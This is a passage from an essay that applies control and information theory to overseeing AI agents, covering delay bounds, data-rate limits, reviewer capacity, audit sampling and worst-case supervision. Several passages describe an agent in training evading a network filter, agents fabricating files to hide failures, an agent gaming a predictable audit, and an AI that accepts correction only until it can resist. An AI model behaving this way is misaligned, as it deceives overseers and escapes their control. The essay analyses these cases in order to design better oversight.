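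The law covers every regulator that meets its conditions, whatever method the designer used. The regulator and the regulated system must be linear and must not change over time, with one measured outcome and one action. The closed loop must be stable. L must also die away fast enough at high frequencies, and Ariaei, Jonckheere and Chang (2022), in *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems*, give the form of the law for loops where it doesn't. In the notation above, the right-hand side then has the extra term

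−(π/2) × lim sL(s), as s goes to infinity.

For the textbook system 100/(s + 1) under unit feedback, for example, the extra term is −50π, and feedback reduces disturbances at every frequency. But this requires a sensor and an actuator that respond instantly. If we add the two short lags from the similar system and keep the gain low enough for the loop to be stable, the extra term vanishes and the total returns to zero.

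Bode's integral also does not constrain feedforward. A supervisor who knows that claims rise every Monday can raise the limit on Sunday night without amplifying disturbances at other frequencies.

### Why the worst amplification has a floor

A designer cannot make the deterioration negligible by spreading it thinly over the infinitely many frequencies the integral covers. Gunter Stein, who worked on flight controls at Honeywell, explained why in a 1989 lecture, "Respect the Unstable", later printed as Stein (2003). He proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. To spread it thinly, the loop would have to respond in a precisely known way over a huge range of frequencies. Real equipment does this only up to some frequency, which Stein called the available bandwidth, Ωₐ. Beyond it the designer can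 count on little more than the response dying away, so nearly all the dirt has to lie below Ωₐ.

This gives the worst amplification a floor. With one unstable mode of rate p, even a regulator that spreads the dirt evenly amplifies disturbances by

e^(πp/Ωₐ),

and it gets no suppression anywhere in return. Stein considered regulators that also suppress slow disturbances, with a sensitivity that rises in proportion to frequency up to some frequency Ω₁ and then stays level up to Ωₐ. For this shape the same calculation gives a floor of

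e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

A regulator that acts in steps cannot spread amplification over ever higher frequencies, because the signals it receives cannot vary faster than one reversal per step. If uncorrected errors grow by a factor of a at each step, the average of ln|S| across frequencies is ln a, so the worst amplification is at least a. If a refund agent's uncorrected errors doubled every day, a supervisor who made corrections daily would at least double the effect of some pattern of disturbance, however well the corrections were chosen.

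### An aircraft at the limit

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it unstable on purpose, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which wastes lift and adds weight, and because an unstable one can respond faster to commands. They wanted only a slight instability at supersonic speeds, but this made the aircraft severely unstable at lower speeds, where the unstable mode grew at a rate of up to 6 per second. At that rate, a deviation doubled about every 0.12 seconds. Stein compared flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

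The available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, or 6 cycles per second. Above that frequency, the fuselage began to bend, and the flight computers, which updated 80 times a second, stopped passing signals on accurately. The designers wanted good performance up to Ω₁ = 3 radians per second. The formula gives e^((18.8 + 3)/40), or 1.73, and Stein read about 1.75 off a graph.

That was too high for the military specification, which required the loop to tolerate an extra lag of 45 degrees (an eighth of a cycle). The best regulator of Stein's shape tolerated 35 degrees. Several teams worked on the problem with modern design software, which obscured the limit until late in the project, and none found an acceptable regulator. The aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. It then completed 374 test flights without incident, despite the smaller margin. For later aircraft, Stein's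 rule of thumb was an available bandwidth of at least ten times the rate of the unstable mode.

### Corrections that are too weak

Bode's integral assumes no limit on the size or speed of the regulator's corrections. Stein stressed that a regulator with limited corrections can stabilize an unstable system only near its target. Suppose a deviation x grows at the rate px and the regulator can reduce it at a rate of at most U. Once x exceeds U/p, the deviation grows even under the maximum correction. If the wrong records in a shop's database breed more wrong records at 10 percent a day and the staff can repair 100 a day, they can never work off a backlog of more than 1,000. If they need a week to notice the problem, a backlog of about 500 will have grown to 1,000 by the time they start repairs.

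Stein interpreted the 1986 Chernobyl disaster this way, although he called the interpretation simplified and his own. At low power, more steam in the reactor's tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. At normal power, other effects outweighed this one and the reactor was stable, so the operating rules forbade sustained running below 700 megawatts. During preparations for an experiment, power fell to 30 megawatts. The operators brought it back to 200 by withdrawing control rods until only six to eight remained, although the required minimum was 30. They also disabled two sets of automatic shutdown circuits. When the experiment began, steam built up and the automatic controller drove in every rod it had at full speed. In Stein's words, this was "too little control authority, applied too slowly." Power rose to perhaps 100 times the rated level.

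Stein estimated that the reactor's unstable mode grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, equivalent to that of a ten-foot stick, which most people could balance. This made the reactor much less unstable than the X-29. He thought there would have been time to save it if the shutdown circuits had been working, and he blamed the designers for relying on written rules when they could have installed hardware to enforce them.

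### The price of delay

Wiener's worry about slow overseers can now be quantified. If a deviation grows exponentially at rate p, a regulator that responds τ seconds late has to cancel a deviation e^(pτ) times as large as the one it measured. Any measurement error grows by the same factor.

Leong and Doyle (2016) prove an exact version in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*. It concerns the complementary sensitivity, T = L/(1 + L), the share of a measurement error that reaches the outcome. The proof has four steps.

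1. Engineers treat L as a function of a number s, where s = iω stands for a steady oscillation and s = p for growth at rate p. At s = p the unstable system's response is infinite, so T(p) = 1.
2. A delay of τ multiplies L by e^(−τs). T therefore has the form e^(−τs)M(s), and since T(p) = 1, M(p) must be e^(pτ).
3. The closed loop is stable, so M is a smooth function for every s with a positive real part. By the maximum modulus theorem, no value of M there can exceed its peak over the steady oscillations.
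4. A delay changes the timing of a steady oscillation and leaves its size alone, so |T| and |M| have the same peak.

The peak of |T| is therefore at least e^(pτ). If a deviation doubles in time D when left alone, this equals 2^(τ/D).

Leong and Doyle apply the bound to a person balancing a stick, who reacts about 0.3 seconds late. For a weight at the end of a light stick one metre long, p is 3.1 per second and the floor is 2.6. For a 25-centimetre stick the floor is 6.5, which is why short sticks are harder to balance, and practice cannot lower it. Someone who watches the middle of the metre stick faces a floor of about 15, because the stick can swing while its middle stays almost still. A supervisor could make the same mistake by watching a total that hardly moves while the agent's behaviour changes.

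By the small-gain test, a regulator tolerates a relative error in its model of less than 1/|T| at each frequency. With an unstable mode and a delay, an error that the regulator can tolerate at every frequency can be no larger than e^(−pτ), which is 39 percent for the metre stick and 15 percent for the short one. A slower regulator therefore needs a more accurate model, which links the two kinds of limit.

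The bound has conditions much like those of Bode's integral. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) uses a related bound to study regulators that learn to interpret their sensors, and notes that it holds for linear regulators of linear systems with one input and one output. A language model that supervises another model is neither linear nor limited to one measurement, so the exact number need not apply to it. The reasoning about late corrections carries over better, as long as the deviation grows exponentially.

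### Thirty-five seconds

AI developers sometimes publish part of the loop delay for their systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the same figure. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the delay arises because the system that checks whether a job may continue stores its answers for a short time. The company wants to make the stop immediate.

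As an illustration only, suppose a regulator had to keep some quantity in an AI system near a target, with a total loop delay of 35 seconds.

| Doubling time of a deviation | Smallest possible peak of T | Largest tolerable model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.007 | 99% |
| 1 minute | 1.5 | 67% |
| 5 seconds | 128 | 0.8% |

The delay hardly matters if the doubling time is an hour, but it would make the system nearly impossible to steer if the doubling time were five seconds. OpenAI has not reported a doubling time for any of its models, and there is no evidence that any of them has an unstable mode that grows this fast.

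Halting an agent is also a different task from steering it. If an agent has sent three harmful messages when the order comes, and the number doubles every five seconds, it will have sent 384 by the time it stops. The number again grows by a factor of 128, but only once. The overseer doesn't have to count the messages accurately or calculate the right correction, and a mistake cannot feed back into the next correction. Halting is therefore far less demanding than steering, if stopping is safe and people can tolerate what happens before the agent stops.

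The 35 seconds also cover only the last part of the loop, after someone or something has noticed the problem and decided to act. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident from September 2026, before OpenAI announced the new system. An agent in training got past a network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The whole loop took about 2 hours and 42 minutes. In that time, a deviation that doubled every hour would have grown to 6.5 times its original size.

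If the halt order had immediately followed the acknowledgement and taken 35 seconds, the delay would have been under 16 minutes and the growth about 1.2 times. The 12 minutes before the alert would have made up about three quarters of that delay. An instant stop would shorten it by less than 4 percent, so faster detection would help more. The new system can also help with the decision, because it lets monitoring models pause a job directly when they rate the risk high enough.

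### Self-improvement as a control problem

Some researchers expect AI systems to undergo recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each version helps build a more capable one. A classic argument holds that developers would have to give the first version exactly the right values, because any small error would compound over successive versions. Millidge (2025), in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, replies that this argument overlooks feedback.

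Spacecraft reach Mars by measuring their course and correcting it. Millidge imagines engineers who instead try to aim the rocket perfectly at launch and never adjust it. They could correctly show that tiny disturbances at launch become misses of millions of kilometres, and wrongly conclude that spaceflight is impossible. Millidge argues that AI developers could also rely on correction, by starting with a reasonably well-aligned model, testing it after each round and pushing it back when it drifts. They would need sensors, such as evaluations and tools that read a model's internal activity, and actuators, such as further training. They would also need a definition of the target and at least a rough idea of which way each correction pushes the model. Millidge takes delay seriously but thinks it is easier to handle here than in physical systems, because developers can pause the process while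 they run their tests.

The argument is right that sensitivity to a starting error does not make a system uncontrollable, as the doubling errors in earlier examples show. But the cruise to Mars is an easy case. An error in a coasting spacecraft's direction grows roughly in proportion to time, so correcting it some days later takes only a little more fuel. The launch resembles the classic argument more closely, since a rocket balancing on its exhaust has an unstable mode. Engineers have solved that problem too, but with sensors and actuators that respond much faster than the rocket falls over.

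Pausing removes much of the harm from delay, but not all of it. Suppose each round multiplies a deviation by *a*. If the evaluators pause the process, measure the deviation and correct it before the next round, the deviation doesn't grow while they think. But any error in their measurement remains as a deviation after the correction, and is multiplied by *a* before they can measure again. Shorter rounds make *a* smaller, so checking more often helps for a given quality of evaluation.

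One reader of Millidge's post objected that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, so nobody can plot a course towards good values and notice departures from it. The results on ignorance partly answer this objection, because feedback can succeed without a detailed model. But they all assume that the regulator can measure the outcome.

Another reader disputed that assumption, arguing that developers have only a vague idea of the target and no reliable way to measure how far a model is from it. With a reliable measure, the reader said, they could adjust the model's weights until it reached the target and would not need control theory. Without one, they would run into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The claim about weights goes too far, because adjusting them step by step towards a measured target is itself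 feedback and can overshoot or have side effects. The point about measurement is harder to answer. Feedback makes the outcome follow the measurement, including its errors. If the system has an unstable mode that grows at rate p and a delay τ, feedback multiplies those errors by at least e^(pτ) at some frequency.

A third reader pointed out that control theory usually deals with quantities that change smoothly, while self-improvement proceeds in finite jumps and may cross thresholds at which behaviour changes abruptly. The thresholds are an obstacle because small corrections tested on one side may have quite different effects on the other. The jumps alone are not, since much of the theory covers regulators and systems that move in steps.

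The objection most relevant to these limits came from a reader who thought Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists. According to this reader, the pessimists think that the first AI already has the wrong goals and accepts correction only because it is too weak to gain by resisting, and that later versions with the same goals will resist. This argument doesn't depend on deviations growing from one version to the next, so it needs no unstable mode, and Bode's integral and the delay bound don't support it. Millidge's appeal to feedback doesn't refute it either, because the corrections would stop working just when overseers needed them. Millidge's plan does assume an AI that starts out cooperative, or at least does not act strongly against being paused.

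### Whether an unstable mode exists

The delay bound and the extra term in Bode's integral matter only if some deviation grows exponentially when left uncorrected. Nobody has shown this for recursive self-improvement. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI cited its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on "the potential of recursive self-improvement", which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that any deviation would grow exponentially.

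The p in the formulas is the growth rate of a departure from what the overseer wants. An AI system's abilities can double every few months while it stays as close to its instructions as before, so rapid progress alone would not establish the value of p. To estimate p, developers could plant a small flaw in a copy of the process, much as the shop could plant wrong precedents, and see whether the copy drifts further from the original over several rounds. A steady difference would mean that p is about zero, though only for the flaws and range of abilities they tested.

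Instability is sometimes a design choice, as it was in the X-29. A developer could remove a likely source of it by breaking the loop in which errors cause more errors. The refund agent could treat only decisions that a person has reviewed as precedents. An agent that can start copies of itself could have a fixed quota of copies, and developers could keep a model's output out of its successor's training data until somebody has checked it. If this brings p to zero or below, the delay factor e^(pτ) falls to 1 or less and no longer forces any amplification. The total in Bode's integral falls to zero, but the trade-off between slow and fast disturbances remains. These measures reduce performance somewhat, as the drag from a tail does for an aircraft, and competition may tempt developers to skip them.

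Removing the instability also makes a failure of the regulator less dangerous. Stein wrote that when the controller of an unstable aircraft fails, "you eject or you die." The X-29 therefore carried three digital control channels that voted on each command, and three analog backups of a different design in case all the digital channels shared a mistake. Three copies of the same monitoring model could all share a mistake in the same way. OpenAI's system can use a simpler safeguard. 凤凰网 reports that if the system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, it blocks all further requests for model output until it works again. An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for a repair, and an AI service can do so only as long as the people who depend on it can manage without it for a while.

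## How much information regulation needs

A fast halt order helps only if somebody knows when to give it, and Wiener's overseer did not. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, makes it possible to calculate how much information a regulator needs.

### Uncertainty in bits

Conant and Ashby used entropy to measure the spread of outcomes. The entropy of a quantity X is also roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find its value. If an agent is faulty on one day in a hundred, the entropy of "faulty or not" is only 0.08 bits per day, because the answer is nearly always no.

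The mutual information between X and another quantity C is

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C),

where H(X|C) is again the uncertainty about X that remains once we know C. Let X be the state of the regulated system and C the regulator's action. As with the sleeping overseer, I(X;C) is zero if a supervisor approves every request, even after reading every page of the log.

### One bit for one bit

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a regulator gains by looking before it acts:

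ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy that the regulator removes from the system with one action chosen after an observation. ΔH(open) is the most that any single action could remove without an observation. A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, specifies that this maximum is taken over every possible starting distribution, because an action may work better on the narrower set of states that remains after an observation.

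Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the regulator can either leave it alone or flip it. If the regulator doesn't look, the switch stays as uncertain as before, so ΔH(open) is zero. If it looks, it gains one bit and can make sure the switch ends up off. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the regulator gains only 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up on one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the regulator has removed 0.53 bits, the same amount it gained.

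Once a regulator has seen its reading and chosen an action c, it is in the position of a blind regulator that starts with less uncertainty, H(X|c). It can remove at most ΔH(open) of that uncertainty, so on average at least H(X|C) − ΔH(open) remains. This minimum also holds for an observer who doesn't know which action the regulator chose, because that observer is at least as uncertain as one who does. Subtracting the minimum from H(X) proves the bound.

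The regulator needs information here only because the two starting positions lead to different final positions whether it leaves the switch alone or flips it. If it also had a button that turned the switch off from either position, ΔH(open) would be one bit and the regulator could act without knowing the switch's position. An agent's stop button works this way, so the bound restricts only an overseer who wants the agent to keep working.

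A regulator can also waste the information it has. Suppose that the errors in a refund total are normally distributed, and that a spot check measures each one with independent normal noise of the same variance. By Touchette and Lloyd's formulas, the check provides half a bit of information about the error. A supervisor who subtracts the full measured error replaces the original error with equally large noise and gains nothing. Subtracting half the measured error halves the variance, which reduces the error's entropy by the full half bit.

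Ashby compared his law of requisite variety with Shannon's tenth theorem, which concerns a message garbled by noise and a second channel that carries corrections. The corrections can remove no more noise than that channel's capacity allows. In Ashby's comparison, the disturbance is the noise and the regulator is the correction channel. The message is a constant, because the regulator is meant to produce the same outcome every time.

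Ashby's law counts all of the regulator's moves, whereas the newer bound counts only the information those moves carry about the system, I(X;C). A supervisor who approves or rejects claims by tossing a coin has one bit of variety per decision. But the coin contains no information about the claims, so I(X;C) is zero and the supervisor removes no uncertainty.

The bound covers a single action, but *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes a similar result for repeated actions on physical systems. Like other results about entropy, the bound doesn't account for which outcome occurs. It also doesn't give the rate at which a regulator needs information when errors keep growing.

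### The data-rate theorem

Suppose an error x grows by a factor a at each step:

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

Here u is the regulator's action and w is a disturbance that can lie anywhere in a range of width W. A sensor measures x exactly but can send the regulator only one of M messages per step, or R = log₂ M bits.

Let Δ be the width of the range in which x might lie, given what the regulator knows.

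1. The message narrows the range to one of at most M parts. At least one part is Δ/M wide or wider, and x may be in it.
2. The regulator's action moves this part towards the target but doesn't make it narrower.
3. The system then stretches it by a factor of a, and the new disturbance widens it by W.

In the worst case, therefore,

Δₜ₊₁ ≥ aΔₜ/M + W.

If M is less than or equal to a, the range widens forever. If M is greater than a and the sensor divides the range into M equal parts, the width settles at W/(1 − a/M). The regulator therefore needs more than log₂ a bits per step. The table shows the case in which errors double at each step (a = 2) and W is 1.

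| Messages per step | Bits per step | Final width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | grows forever |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.14 |

A regulator that aims for the middle of the range can miss by half the range's width. More bits reduce this miss towards 0.5 but never below it, because the regulator has to act before it sees the next disturbance. Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, proved that every regulator with this constraint, including one that uses machine learning, has such a minimum error. The minimum depends only on how unpredictable the next disturbance is given all the earlier ones. Better forecasts lower it, but more data about the present state do not.

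If several quantities grow at once, the same argument works with volumes in place of widths. The required rate is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable growth factors:

R > Σ log₂ |aᵢ|, over every i with |aᵢ| > 1.

With growth factors of 2, 3 and 0.5, the regulator needs more than 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 bits per step. The third quantity shrinks by itself, so it adds nothing. According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), researchers first proved the result for one variable, and Tatikonda and Mitter then extended it to several variables with bounded noise. Nair and Evans showed in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (2005) that the same rate is the threshold for keeping the average squared error bounded when the noise has no upper limit.

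The theorem assumes a linear system, but the sensor and the regulator can follow any rule, with unlimited memory and computing power. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that, for nonlinear systems, holding a system at a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilizing it from any starting state are different problems. The formula still gives the rate required to hold a system at a point if one uses the growth factors of small deviations from that point.

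How the sensor encodes its messages also matters. Gupta and Murray note in their *Lecture Summary* that when the noise has no upper limit, the sensor has to adapt the range of its scale. A report form whose highest box is "over $10,000" will eventually fail, because the supervisor can't tell from it whether the overspend is $11,000 or $11 million.

Good information does not help much if the regulator's actions are unreliable. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) measures this limit in bits too. Suppose a regulator sees the error exactly, but each correction works only with probability q and otherwise has no effect. By the paper's formula, the capacity for keeping the average squared error bounded is −½ log₂(1 − q) bits per step. With q = 0.75 this is 1 bit, so the regulator fails if uncorrected errors more than double at each step. A supervisor who could see everything would still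 face this limit if the agent ignored one correction in four at random.

### Ten bits per second

To apply the theorem to a human overseer, we need to know how fast people take in information and act on it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) used decades of measurements to estimate this rate at about 10 bits per second. For example, an advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits per second.

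Their estimates for other tasks are similar: about 5 bits per second for laboratory tests in which people react to one of several signals, about 13 for listening to English, and 28 to 45 for reading. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the figure of 10 bits per second because the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Their objection matters little here, because supervising an agent is mostly deliberate, and Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

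A process whose errors double every minute creates one bit of uncertainty per minute, or 1/60 of a bit per second. By the data-rate theorem alone, a person who takes in 10 bits per second could therefore control about 600 such processes, or about 36,000 if the errors doubled every hour. The calculation counts only how fast the errors grow, not how much text the processes produce.

No real person could supervise 600 such processes. The overseer would have to absorb a yes-or-no report every tenth of a second, all day. The reports would also have to be in the best possible code, which has no redundancy and so looks like random characters. Zheng and Meister point out that expert typists slow down sharply when copying random characters.

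Errors in the reports lower the limit further. If one report in ten is wrong at random, each report carries 0.53 bits, as with the faulty sensor, and the limit falls to about 320 processes at best.

The relevance of the information probably matters more. Suppose an overseer reads ordinary logs at 40 bits per second, and one bit in a thousand concerns growing errors. The overseer then gets 0.04 relevant bits per second, enough for two processes.

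*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measured rate counts the distinctions that change the outcome of a given task. For a typist, these are the choices of key. The rate therefore doesn't measure comprehension, and a typist can copy a contract at 10 bits per second without noticing that it is a bad deal. Zheng and Meister used tasks with a clear criterion for a correct answer, while overseers often have to work out what the right answer is.

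### What overseers of AI agents take in

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who oversee AI agents fall far short of what the job requires. An agent produces plans, reasoning, calls to other software and messages between its components faster than anyone can properly review them. Some of these change or disappear before the overseer can look at them. The overseer may be unable to find out even simple things, such as why the agent chose a particular tool.

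Agents also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to the requests but keep approving them, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who took shortcuts when overseeing coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

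They also argue that overseers' capacity declines with use. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators who rarely have to act lose the skill they need when the machine fails. If developers then train agents on tired users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which weaken oversight further.

This position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure how much information an overseer can take in. Some of its evidence is users' own reports or early results from other activities, such as writing essays with an AI system. It makes a good case that attention and skill can decline, but gives no rate of decline to put into a formula.

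An organization could measure part of this by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, which is one of the paper's remedies. Suppose 10 percent of outputs are faulty, and the reviewer catches 65 percent of the faults without raising false alarms. The verdicts then provide about 0.25 bits of information per output about which outputs are faulty, out of a possible 0.47. If the reviewer gets tired and approves everything, this falls to zero, even if the reviewer spends just as long reading.

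### How many outputs to review

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a formula for how much an overseer has to review. Let s be the share of an agent's outputs that are right before any correction, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches and fixes, and r the share of outputs that the reviewer looks at. The share that is right after review is

s + (1 − s)cr.

If the target is p, the reviewer must look at a share of at least

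r = (p − s) / ((1 − s)c).

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55 percent of the time, the target is 80 percent, and the reviewer catches 65 percent of errors. The formula gives 0.25/0.2925, so the reviewer must check about 85 percent of outputs. Reviewing every output would raise accuracy only to 84 percent. If the agent were right 75 percent of the time, reviewing 31 percent of outputs would be enough to reach the target.

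The model simplifies by treating every output as either right or wrong and every error as equally important. It also assumes that the catch rate stays the same however much the reviewer reads. Fatigue is a reason to doubt this last assumption. If the heavy workload in Azevedo's example lowered the catch rate from 65 to 55 percent, the reviewer would miss the target even after checking every output.

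The formula also assumes that errors are no more common in the outputs under review than in the rest. Suppose an automatic check used one bit per output to mark half of the outputs, and the marked half always contained all the errors. Nine in ten of the marked outputs would then be wrong, and the reviewer could reach the target by reading 43 percent of all outputs instead of 85 percent.

Review can also hide information from whoever decides how much freedom to give the agent. In another of Azevedo's examples, the agent's measured accuracy rises from 67 to 90 percent when a reviewer fixes 70 percent of its errors. A manager who sees only the corrected work will overestimate the agent's accuracy by about a third. Azevedo therefore wants decisions about autonomy to depend on the uncorrected results.

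### When a short summary is enough

An overseer who has to read everything can run out of capacity. If an agent writes 500,000 words of logs a day, at 5 bits per word, reading them at 40 bits per second takes more than 17 hours. But a supervisor can make many decisions with very little of the information in the logs. To keep refunds within a budget, a supervisor can use the daily total, which fits into 17 bits for any whole number of dollars up to $100,000. Listing 100 wrong records out of 10,000 by number takes only about 1,300 bits.

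In such cases the hard part is producing the summary. The data-rate theorem leaves out this work because it assumes that a sensor located at the system observes it perfectly and has unlimited computing power. Reporting that a day's refunds included a fraud takes one bit, but finding the fraud may take a skilled investigator a week. So the bottleneck in controlling AI agents is often the work of finding out what to report, rather than how much information people can absorb.

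The claim is stronger when the overseer can't say in advance what matters. A program can add up payments because somebody has decided that the total is important, but nobody can write a similar program for every way an agent might embarrass the shop. Mitchell and colleagues stress that developers can't list all the failures of an agent they designed to be flexible. The overseer must then either read much more or trust someone else's judgement of what to leave out.

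That trust is easier to justify for a total that comes straight from the bank's records than for a report that the agent writes about itself, which depends on the agent's honesty. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. They suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions.

Such an audit can be small even if the record is huge. If a summary misreports 5 percent of an agent's decisions, a random sample of 59 decisions will include at least one misreported decision with 95 percent probability, whether the agent made ten thousand decisions or ten million. If the summary misreports only one decision in a thousand, the sample must be about 3,000. Random checks are therefore good at detecting a summary that is often wrong, but poor at detecting one that leaves out a single large payment.

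## Agents that respond to their regulator

A random audit catches a summary that accidentally misreports many decisions. But if an agent knew in advance which 59 decisions its supervisor would sample, it could report those correctly and misreport any of the others. Most of the disturbances discussed so far came from noise, growth or ignorance, and did not depend on what the regulator was about to do. A capable agent may well have a model of its supervisor, as the theorems on world models suggest, and can use it to anticipate what the supervisor will do.

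### Who moves second

Suppose an agent processes refunds in a morning batch and an afternoon batch, and its supervisor has time to check only one batch. The agent hides one improper refund.

| Improper refund is in | Supervisor checks morning | Supervisor checks afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Morning batch | catch | miss |
| Afternoon batch | miss | catch |

In Ashby's game, the regulator sees the disturbance before it moves. A supervisor who knows which batch holds the refund catches it every time, but if the agent learns which batch the supervisor will check, it puts the refund in another and is never caught. Only the order of moves has changed, since the table and each player's variety are the same in both cases. A regulator that moves first can guarantee a good outcome only if one of its columns is good in every row, as with a stop button that is safe to press in any situation.

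The supervisor can recover part of the guarantee by waiting until the agent has finished, then tossing a coin to decide whether to audit its work. Even an agent that knows the method is caught half the times it cheats, and one that cheats every day for ten days has about a one in a thousand chance of escaping. This works only if the agent can't predict the coin toss. If it can read the random numbers that the audit program will use, it can again choose its actions in response to the supervisor's choice.

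Moving first can also help the supervisor. Suppose the agent gains one point from an improper refund that goes undetected and loses two when the supervisor finds it. If the supervisor publicly commits to checking a large enough random batch, the agent can expect to lose points by cheating. But deterrence requires some knowledge of what the agent wants.

### Planning for the worst case

A regulator can avoid guessing an agent's motives by treating every disturbance as an opponent's move. Başar and Bernhard's *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* develops this idea as a dynamic game. *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator* (Rawlings and Mannini, 2025) compares it with the ordinary regulator, which minimizes a cost. The worst-case regulator minimizes the cost that results when an opponent picks the most damaging disturbance whose total size is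 within some limit. H-infinity control, the best-known version, keeps the ratio of the cost to the squared disturbance as low as possible.

For a small example, let x be a shop's overspending on refunds. Each day the supervisor removes a share K of it, and then a new push w arrives:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − K)xₜ + wₜ.

If corrections and errors carry equal weight, the loss for a day is x² + (Kx)². The table gives the long-run value of this loss per unit of squared disturbance.

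| Share removed each day | Random pushes | Worst pattern of pushes |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| K = 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The choice K = 0.62 is best if the pushes are random and independent. It does worst against a long run of equal pushes in the same direction, which lets overspending pile up. With K = 1, nothing carries over from one day to the next, so the cost is exactly twice the squared disturbance whatever the pattern. Compared with K = 0.62, this raises the cost of random disturbances by 24 percent and lowers the worst-case cost by 45 percent. The increase brings no benefit if the agent was never going to push in the worst pattern.

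This method needs a model of how disturbances affect the outcome, but no theory of the agent's goals. The guaranteed bound grows with the disturbance, so a bound of "at most twice the disturbance" offers little protection if the agent can make the disturbance as large as it likes. The method also assumes that the agent can only choose the disturbance, w. If the agent disables the supervisor's corrections, it changes the system's equation and the guarantee no longer applies.

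### Models fitted before the regulator acted

The supervisor could base its regulation on records of past behaviour instead of assuming the worst. But in the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical model fitted under one policy is a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, concerns a related failure.

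Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund claims a week. Of the 400 that come with a photo, 8 are fraudulent, and of the 600 without one, 120 are. The shop tells its agent to pay claims with photos at once and check the rest, expecting to let through 8 fraudulent claims a week. If half of the 120 fraudsters who sent no photo start attaching one, it lets through 68. Lucas's critique applies to the forecast of 8 because the records, though accurate, described claimants who had nothing to gain from a photo. Once the shop relied on photos, they became a worse sign of honesty, as Goodhart's law predicts.

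This can happen without anyone being dishonest. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Old data still has some use under Lucas's critique. Relationships that don't depend on anyone's choices still hold after a policy changes, and a supervisor can try to model the choices too, for instance by estimating how hard it is to fake a photo. The usual, cruder response is to wait for new data, refit the model and repeat.

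### When refitting settles

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this repeated refitting comes to rest. Let θ be the model's parameters. Each round, the regulator collects the data that people or agents produce in response to the current θ, and picks the new θ with the lowest average loss on those data. Three numbers matter:

- The sensitivity ε limits the response. Changing θ by one unit moves the distribution of the data by at most ε units. (The distance between two distributions is the average distance one has to shift probability to turn one into the other.)
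- The curvature γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward in θ. A loss with a flat bottom has γ = 0.
- The smoothness constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss in θ can change, per unit of change in θ or in the data.

If

ε < γ/β,

refitting converges to a single stable model, which is the best fit to the data it brings about. Each round shrinks the distance to it by a factor of εβ/γ or better. The threshold is tight in the sense that for any ε at or above γ/β there are cases in which refitting never settles, though in other cases it may.

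Suppose a shop sets its agent's budget each month to the amount the agent spent the month before. The agent treats a larger budget as permission to spend more, and spends 10 + εθ thousand dollars when its budget is θ thousand dollars. With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1.

| Response ε | Budget in successive months, in thousands |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8, and so on towards 20 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4, and so on without limit |

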